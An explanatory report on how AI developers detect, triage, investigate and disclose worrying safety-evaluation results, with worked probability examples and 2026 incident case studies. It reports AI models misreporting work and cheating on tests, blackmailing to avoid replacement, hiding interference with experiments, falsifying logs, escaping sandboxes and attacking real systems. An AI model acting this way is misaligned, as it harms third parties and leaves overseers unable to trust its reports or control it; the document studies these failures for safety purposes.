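# How AI developers respond to concerning safety evaluation results, and their duties to investigate them

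## Safety evaluations and the steps that can follow a worrying result

Companies that build large AI models run safety evaluations, which test the models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They use the results to judge the risk of training a model further, using it in-house or releasing it to the public. Many results cause no alarm, but a few show that a model can now do something dangerous, or that it behaves in a way the company did not expect and cannot yet explain. Someone then has to decide how serious the result is, who should know about it and whether work on the model continues.

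Other industries have made such decisions badly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from a safety expectation because no disaster follows. Whether AI companies are doing the same depends on how they respond to each worrying result, which in turn depends on who runs the tests and what procedure, if any, applies afterwards.

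### Who tests, and when

Developers run most safety evaluations of their models themselves, but they also hire or invite outsiders. Before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its GPT-4o model in 2024, it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers (people who attack a model on purpose to find its faults). They had access to snapshots of the model at different stages of training, as OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Governments have also set up testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Independent evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception. An outsider can normally test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

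Testing starts well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in sandboxes (closed computing environments). Employees then use it for practical work during internal deployment, which is followed by external deployment. The early stages matter because a model can do damage before customers use it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

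Evaluators do not always test exactly the same version of a model that customers get. In a 2025 survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said it had released the same model it tested. It added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, and then confirmed the automated results on the final version.

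### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network. A propensity evaluation tests whether a model tends to do something unwanted when it has the chance. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates the difference with a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. Testing whether the system can write such code would not show whether it does so unprompted, or vice versa.

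In a capability evaluation, testers try to get the best performance they can from the model. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not push hard enough or gave it poor tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a particular way in the test situations. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research for "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases across these tests. The researchers designed the test situations to elicit this behaviour, so the figure does not predict how often o3 would do it in ordinary use.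 Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make the measured rate differ from the rate in ordinary use.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set levels of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections, and nine set out when evaluations take place. Most also include some commitment to hold a model back if the protections fall short.

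These documents change often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4. OpenAI has two frameworks. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of new laws in California and the European Union, while the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI is now revising the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

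Developers report a model's test results and safeguards in a system card, usually published on the day of release. OpenAI also committed to publishing separate reports on capabilities and on safeguards with each launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Publication tied to a launch doesn't cover worrying results from models that the company never releases. Anthropic's policy now also provides for Risk Reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to request external review of these reports.

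### Threshold results and anomalies

A threshold result is a worrying result that reaches, or may reach, a level defined in the developer's safety framework, and the developer has written down in advance what should follow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal rule as an "if-then" pair. If a measure of risk reaches a set value, a matching measure of protection must also reach a set value. If it cannot, the company pauses development or deployment until it can.

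OpenAI applied a rule of this type to its Astra model in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before a model is deployed, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It then paused activities with Astra that did not meet its tighter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but the framework already specified the kind of response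 required. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in its post *Path to Astra*.

There is usually no such rule for an anomaly, which is a result or behaviour that the developer did not expect and cannot yet explain. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks deal with categories chosen beforehand, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The scores cover only what companies had published, so a developer may well have an internal procedure that earned it no points, but an outsider cannot tell whether it does.

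Propensity results are especially likely to be anomalies because most thresholds measure ability. For example, OpenAI's second tier for loss of control requires that a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A model that occasionally gives a false account of its own work falls far short of that tier, but someone should still find out why it does so.

### From detection to disclosure

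In a hypothetical case of this kind, a company is testing a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself. The evaluators give it 200 programming tasks and instruct it to run the software's tests before it reports back. In 14 of the tasks, the agent reports that all the tests passed, but the log of its commands shows it never ran them. OpenAI named pretending to have completed a task as one of the most common forms of deception in deployed models in 2025, so the case is plausible.

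A full response to the finding has eight steps. Developers publish little about which staff do what. The owners in this table are a composite of common practice, and actual owners vary considerably between companies.

| Step | What it produces | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A record of the behaviour, the model version and the test set-up | Evaluation or monitoring team |
| Triage | A severity rating and a person in charge | Incident team or head of evaluations |
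| Escalation | A decision by someone who can stop or change the work | Senior management, with advice from a safety committee |
| Containment | Immediate limits on what the model can reach or do | Engineering and security teams |
| Investigation | An account of the cause, extent and effects | Researchers who trained and tested the model |
| Correction | A change to the training, the tools or the procedure | Training team |
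| Retest | A fresh measurement of the behaviour | Evaluation team, preferably with outsiders |
| Disclosure | A published account, or a notice to an authority or to other developers | Legal, policy and communications staff |

The problem in the invented case was found only because somebody thought to compare the agent's final message with the log. An evaluator who scored only the finished code would have missed it. OpenAI says it may learn of a possible safety incident through automated monitoring, employee escalation, user feedback, notification from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity. The list is open-ended but does not include evaluation results, which suggests that an evaluator with a strange finding would have to raise it personally.

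Triage is the first judgement of how serious the finding is and who should deal with it. The evaluators check for ordinary explanations, such as a fault in the log or a test program that would not start. Suppose they find none, then learn that colleagues already use the same agent to write code for the company's safety evaluations. Fourteen false reports in a practice exercise now look much more serious, so the incident team raises the severity rating.

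Developers escalate a worrying result to people with the authority to stop or change the work. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in most frameworks who has the final decision or a veto. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. xAI reported that it could quickly roll back or restrict a model, but did not claim to have such a plan.

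Containment limits the harm before anyone knows the cause. The invented company stops the agent from merging code without human review and has a person rerun every test. In a real emergency, the engineers may well take such steps before telling management. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update after finding that the update made the model overly flattering.

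The researchers then look for the root cause, the condition in training, set-up or organisation whose removal would have prevented the behaviour. For example, they might find that the program that graded the agent's work during training read only its final message. The agent could then earn as much reward by claiming success as by achieving it, and in fewer steps. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what was intended. To remove the cause, the training team would rebuild the grader so that it checks the log, then retrain the agent. If they only added an instruction to be honest, the faulty grader would still affect how the next model is trained.

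The retest is easy to skip, and OpenAI's published sequence goes from longer-term fixes to an optional retrospective and external reporting without mentioning one. If the retrained agent makes one false report on the original 200 tasks but nine on 200 new ones, the fix has worked less well than the first figure suggests, perhaps because the agent has learned to recognise the old tasks. After OpenAI trained o3 with a method meant to reduce scheming, the model's rate of covert actions fell to 0.4%, but rare, serious failures remained. OpenAI also warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the result.

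Finally, the company decides what to disclose. It might put both retest figures in the system card, include only the better one, or leave the matter out because the agent crossed no threshold.

### Investigating, reporting, warning and stopping

"Responding" to a result, or "disclosing" it, can involve several different acts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, tries to clarify the terms in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority when a defined event occurs, usually because the law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident response covers containing an incident, limiting the harm and recovering from it.

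For questions of duty, it helps to divide the possible responses slightly differently, into four acts. Investigating is finding out what a result means. Reporting is notifying an authority. Warning is telling those whom the problem could hurt, or who may have the same problem. Stopping is halting training, use or release. The Forum's "incident response" includes both stopping and investigating, but a developer can easily do one without the other. The invented company could scrap its coding agent the same afternoon and train a replacement with the same faulty grader, or it could study the false reports for months while customers go on using the agent.

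In the 2025 survey, OpenAI and xAI both said they had no written policy requiring them to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk. Zhipu AI said it had a policy of notifying a regulator. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a step for checking whether the law requires a report. But notifying a regulator does not by itself warn a customer whose software depends on the agent, or a rival whose training uses a similar grader.

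Developers can share some safety findings with rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A model's false test reports don't fit this scheme well. The closest category is "weaknesses", but the Forum's examples are all attacks or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, not bad habits that a model picked up in training.

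The Frontier Model Forum accepts that anomalies and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late intervention) can matter for safety even when they fall below the threshold for a formal report. It prefers to leave them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad reporting duties would bury important cases among minor ones and discourage candour. The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, so it has an interest in keeping those duties narrow. Its argument about deadlines is stronger. If an authority requires the root cause within a few days, the developer can only guess, because the investigation will barely have begun.

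## When an evaluation result counts as a warning

A warning signal is an observation that raises the probability of a serious problem enough to call for follow-up, even if the problem turns out not to exist. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is still a warning, because alarms go off more often in burning houses than in safe ones. Similarly, an evaluation result is evidence of a flaw if it occurs more often in models that have the flaw than in models that do not.

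Noise is about equally likely whether or not the model has a flaw. The hypothetical coding agent from the last section falsely reported passing its tests in 14 of 200 tasks. If a repeat run gave 16 false reports, the increase would not be a warning, because chance alone can change the count by that much. A broken test gives a bad result for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a log that drops some of the agent's commands. A confirmed harm is more than a warning. Once a customer has shipped broken software because of a false report, the developer knows that the flaw exists and has to limit the damage.

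### How signals add up

Suppose that 2% of models like a developer's new one have a serious hidden flaw, and that an odd test result appears in 60% of models with the flaw and 10% of models without it. These figures are invented, but a developer could estimate real ones by running the test on models it has deliberately trained to have the flaw and on models it trusts. The table shows the results for 100,000 such models as they go through three tests of this kind.

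| Signals so far | Flawed models that show them all | Sound models that show them all | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| One | 1,200 | 9,800 | about 11% |
| Two | 720 | 980 | about 42% |
| Three | 432 | 98 | about 82% |

Each signal multiplies the odds of a flaw by six, because a flawed model has a 60% chance of producing it and a sound model has a 10% chance. The odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 6 to 49 after one signal, 36 to 49 after two, and 216 to 49 after three, so a flaw becomes more likely than not only after the third signal.

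A team that judged each signal alone would start from 2% each time, arrive at 11%, conclude that the model is probably fine, and stop investigating. Its estimate would never exceed 11%, however many signals arrived, even though each calculation was correct. Signals can recur for years in this way, as damage to the O-ring seals did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The table assumes that the signals are independent within each group, flawed and sound. This means that a model that showed the first result is no more likely than others in its group to show the next one. Signals that share a cause break this assumption. If one faulty grading program produced all three odd results, the later two add no evidence and the probability stays at about 11%. If the causes only partly overlap, the probability rises, but by less than the table shows. Suppose that, among models that showed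 the first result, 90% of the flawed ones and 60% of the sound ones also show the second. The second signal then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability reaches about 16% instead of 42%.

This kind of overlap is a current concern in AI testing, where developers often use one model to grade another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators of that model came largely from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That possibility makes a series of matching verdicts weaker evidence, whether the verdicts are reassuring or worrying.

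Clean results are evidence as well. Three signals from three tests give an 82% probability that the model has a problem, but a sound model would produce three signals in thirty such tests on average. A team that counts only the signals will therefore overestimate the danger.

### When to investigate

An investigation is worthwhile if the probability of the flaw, multiplied by the harm that finding it would avoid, exceeds the cost of investigating. If investigating costs $300,000 in staff time and delay, and finding the flaw would avoid $5 million of harm, the break-even probability is 6%. At the starting probability of 2%, the expected benefit is only $100,000, so the developer need not investigate. One signal raises the expected benefit to about $545,000, so the developer should investigate. A developer that waited until a flaw was more likely than not would still not investigate after a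 second signal, when the expected benefit is over $2 million.

The harm avoided is usually less than the full harm, because the investigation may miss the flaw, or ordinary monitoring might have caught it anyway. This hardly matters when the harm is very large. If finding a flaw would avoid $1 billion of damage, the break-even probability falls to 0.03%, and the developer should look for the flaw before any signal appears. This is roughly why developers run safety evaluations. Investigations also vary in size. Reading twenty transcripts takes an afternoon, so a weak signal can justify doing that even when it couldn't justify a month's work.

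The rule covers only whether to investigate. Halting training or delaying a release has different downsides and needs a separate calculation. The quantities in the rule are all guesses, and the people making them may want to launch. A manager who doesn't want to investigate can argue that the probability is only 1%. This is harder if the team wrote down before the test how it would interpret each possible result.

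### Behaviour in contrived scenarios

Evaluators often provoke bad behaviour in invented situations that few customers would create. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", a fictional company's email agent, which could send messages without human approval. Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the company's emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that day with a model with the opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

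The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, compared with 10% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 9% for Qwen3-235B. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. With the threat alone, Opus 4 still did so in 86% of runs, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell to about zero. Adding direct instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, cut the original rate for Opus 4 from 96% to 37%.

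The control runs rule out noise, since the behaviour clearly depended on the situation. But the researchers designed the situation to produce that behaviour, repeatedly revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and writing the emails so that honest persuasion or an appeal to the board seemed hopeless. Anthropic acknowledged that putting so many important facts together may have encouraged the models to use them all. It knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

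*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues against reading much into results like these. It compares them with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers collected striking anecdotes and unknowingly cued the animals to make the right signs. The paper accepts that the blackmail study shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but considers it little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. It also argues that results in this field seem alarming largely because of a menacing cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two. The paper regards this as formally the same as a model wavering between finishing its task and shutting down, though nobody would call the dessert case a threat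 to humanity.

Defenders of contrived evaluations concede that the results don't show how a model typically behaves. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the purpose is to establish that a behaviour can occur and what framing brings it out. It suggests timing how long people take to elicit the behaviour, as a rough guide to how likely it is in the world. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, calls its new cases early warning signs. Their weight depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

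Lynch and colleagues also point to a real incident. A volunteer who maintains a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent put pressure on a person who stood in its way, though not through blackmail, and no researcher had closed off its other options. In one of Lynch and colleagues' new scenarios, a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that the team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Eleven other models hid interference only once in a combined 220 runs. The researchers had tuned the scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using these rates to rank models.

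Much of the disagreement arises because people don't specify which flaw the result is evidence for. The 96% figure is weak evidence that Opus 4 would blackmail people in ordinary office work, because such work rarely resembles the scenario and the control rate was zero. It is much stronger evidence that Anthropic's safety training did not carry over to models acting as agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later attributed the behavior mostly to that gap, since the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tool use. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, but the blackmail result still justified an investigation, and the fault that emerged extended well beyond blackmail.

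### Good results that may be false

A clean result should lower the probability of a flaw. In the worked example, it lowers the probability from 2% to 0.9%, because a flawed model would have shown the odd result 60% of the time. If flawed models usually recognise the test and behave well during it, so that only 15% of them show the odd result, a clean result lowers the probability only to 1.9%, although it looks the same to the developer.

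Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were evaluations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest in their family. The scores also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts. This accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, enough to change the ranking of models.

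Some researchers also question what such scores measure. Summerfield and colleagues criticised earlier work of this type, arguing that sorting transcripts is not the same as recognising that one is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measure.

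A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In 500 further runs of a blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Opus 4 to work out first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the scenario was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was a test. This is only a correlation, and a model's stated reasoning may not match what causes its actions.

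Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of how that awareness affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, according to the system card quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour. Developers should therefore discount good results from these models somewhat, but not disregard them. Li and colleagues note that awareness can also make results look worse, if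 a model behaves badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences.

A perfect score on the blackmail test is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised it as a test. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude Why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside rerun on 22 models, likewise found rates of 0 to 1% for five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, against 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its answers. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results from an expanded version of the test because the model had so often recognised the scenarios, according to the system card, as quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison.

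Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and no other released models, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder for the developer to detect without reducing it much in general. The perfect scores of later Claude models deserve more trust because those models were not trained on such scenarios. In experiments, training on quite different material, in which the model advises people facing ethical dilemmas, also lowered the blackmail rate.

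Honest testers may have to publish their doubts along with a good result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases. When allowed to reason before answering, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The researchers accept that they might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

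An evaluation can also give false reassurance simply because testers didn't push the model hard enough, which is called weak elicitation. Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate was zero in the original blackmail study, but a small addition to the prompt raised it to 12%. Safeguards can also hide an ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly but complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests. A tester who saw only the refusals would learn little about what o1 could do for someone who got round the safeguards.

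A doubtful good result usually leaves the probability of a problem roughly unchanged, so it is neither reassurance nor a warning. It becomes a warning if a sound model would be unlikely to produce it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had. This drop is odd because newer models tend to recognise tests better. The model may be less aware of being tested, or it may be aware and not mention it, and OpenAI's system card allows for both. An unexplained improvement of this kind deserves a closer look.

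### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

METR (2026) tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June and could not settle on a figure for its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

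| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It relied instead on the general trend in AI ability and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. From these it judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. That judgement may well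 be right, but the evidence for it is less direct and comes partly from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The test therefore failed to measure ability, but the same runs are a warning because they are evidence of a tendency to cheat. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the exact rate may not carry over to other settings. However, a defect in METR's tasks cannot explain all the evidence, because there is a similar finding from a different setting. Transformer reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

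METR took some comfort from how open the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that the company would notice worse things too. METR added that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because the models may have learned to evade detection. These positions are consistent, because if visible faults make hidden ones less likely, an absence of visible faults must make hidden ones somewhat more likely.

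### When someone blames the test

Sometimes the test was faulty. In the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, a grader model flagged some runs as sabotage. Human reviewers read a subset of the flagged runs and found that the grader was wrong about all of them. If the Institute had published the grader's figures unchecked, it would have accused the models of sabotage based on the grader's errors.

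Developers can also easily dismiss a real signal by saying the test was faulty. Every test has flaws, such as a clumsy prompt, an artificial setting or a grader that makes mistakes, so anyone who looks for a reason to discount a result will find one. Blaming the test lets the launch go ahead. A team can do this without lying, just by inspecting its bad results more closely than its good ones.

If a fault in the evaluation caused the result, it should have other effects that the team can check. Suppose the engineers say that their coding agent's log drops commands, and that the agent did run the tests in those 14 tasks. Then the tests should have left other traces, such as output files, and the log should also have gaps in tasks where the agent behaved properly. Once the engineers repair the log and rerun the 200 tasks, the false reports should nearly disappear. If 13 come back, the log was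 not the cause. Naming a possible fault without showing that it affected these 14 tasks is a weak reason to dismiss the result.

It also helps to see whether the team discounts good results from the same test, because a fault that discredits the bad ones usually discredits the good ones too. Anthropic applied this standard when it withheld the full Haiku 4.5 results. Later, two measures gave different rates for how often Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic seemed confident the lower one was wrong. The lower rate was the more flattering one, so a self-serving motive for rejecting it is less likely, but the rejection alone does not prove that the measure was faulty.

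Even proof that the test was faulty only cancels the signal. In the worked example, the developer's estimate goes from 11% back to 2%, rather than to the 0.9% that a clean result would have justified. The developer still doesn't have the answer the test was meant to provide, and has to repair the test or get the answer another way.

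## How the cause of a worrying result is investigated

After evaluators rule out a faulty test, they have to find out why the model behaved as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries that treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The chain starts with system factors, which are choices the developer made in advance, such as the training data, the reward signal and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every task). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request or a tool with more access than the task needs. The agent's own errors in understanding or deciding are closest to the harm.

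An investigation that finds only the immediate cause does little good. If an agent deletes a customer's files because it misread an instruction, the developer needs to know why it misread it. Causes can also combine. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem together. In such a case, no single change is faulty, and undoing any one of them might have prevented the problem.

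In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of an investigation that ran into this difficulty. The investigation covered four incidents during tests of hacking ability, in which a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude models attacked real organisations' systems. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

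### Keeping the evidence

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. One of the most useful records is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack it because companies contribute voluntarily and the material can be sensitive.

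A developer also needs to keep the exact version of the model in a form that researchers can still run. This can conflict with containment. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its own researchers from using it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigators OpenAI brought in could not query it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is a sensible first step, but while nobody can use the model, nobody can rerun it to find out what triggered the behaviour.

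The records of that incident also had gaps. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some entries. The falsified entries the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. METR has since argued that developers should protect their logging and monitoring tools as closely as any other critical security system.

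### Reproducing the behaviour and changing the conditions

Investigators usually begin by reading what the model did and the reasons it gave. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the 2026 incidents, separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. Anthropic's models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, so in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, the company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

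Anthropic changed its view after several experiments. In one, the researchers took each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, without the context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise a real system, but something about the situation biased its reading. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

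The researchers also cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting this peaked at about 88% shortly after the model settled on its plan, then fell to about 15% some 180 actions later. When the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of cases instead of 13%. Because the answers varied with the timing and wording of the question, asking only once could have misled an investigator.

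Researchers can test which conditions drive an action by editing the transcript, restarting the model from that point and counting how often it repeats the action. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs added that the target is real | Says the target may be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but still oversteps in about 45% |
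| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target is on the public internet | Never continues by the original route, though 22% of reruns look for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems are in scope, just before the next step | Stops at once in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stops in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engages the real site in about 69% of reruns, often only to read pages |
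| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | About 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

The two models had made what looked like the same mistake, but for different reasons. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real and assumed it had permission, so further proof that the company was real did not change its behavior, while evidence about permission changed it a great deal. Mythos 5 did not stop when it merely suspected that the target was real. It did stop when given a clear statement of scope, but the effect weakened within three turns as the model carried on with its own plan. Better instructions could probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but the same instructions at the start of a run lasting many hours might have had little effect on Mythos 5.

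Reruns can also show that a good outcome was luck. The third model, an internal research model, eventually realised that its target was real and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, but noted that it would need more tests. When the researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off in only about 5.5% of runs.

None of these methods is very reliable alone. An edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, and a model may continue it. For the longer reruns, another Claude model had to invent the responses of the outside systems. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but their descriptions are sometimes fabricated. Language models graded many of the results, and nobody could check every grade by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions most, because a grader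 that is too strict or too lenient skews both results in the same way. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

Developers can also try to reproduce the behaviour from scratch in a new setting. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. These runs don't show how the models would act if they wrongly believed they were in a simulation.

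### Looking for the cause in training

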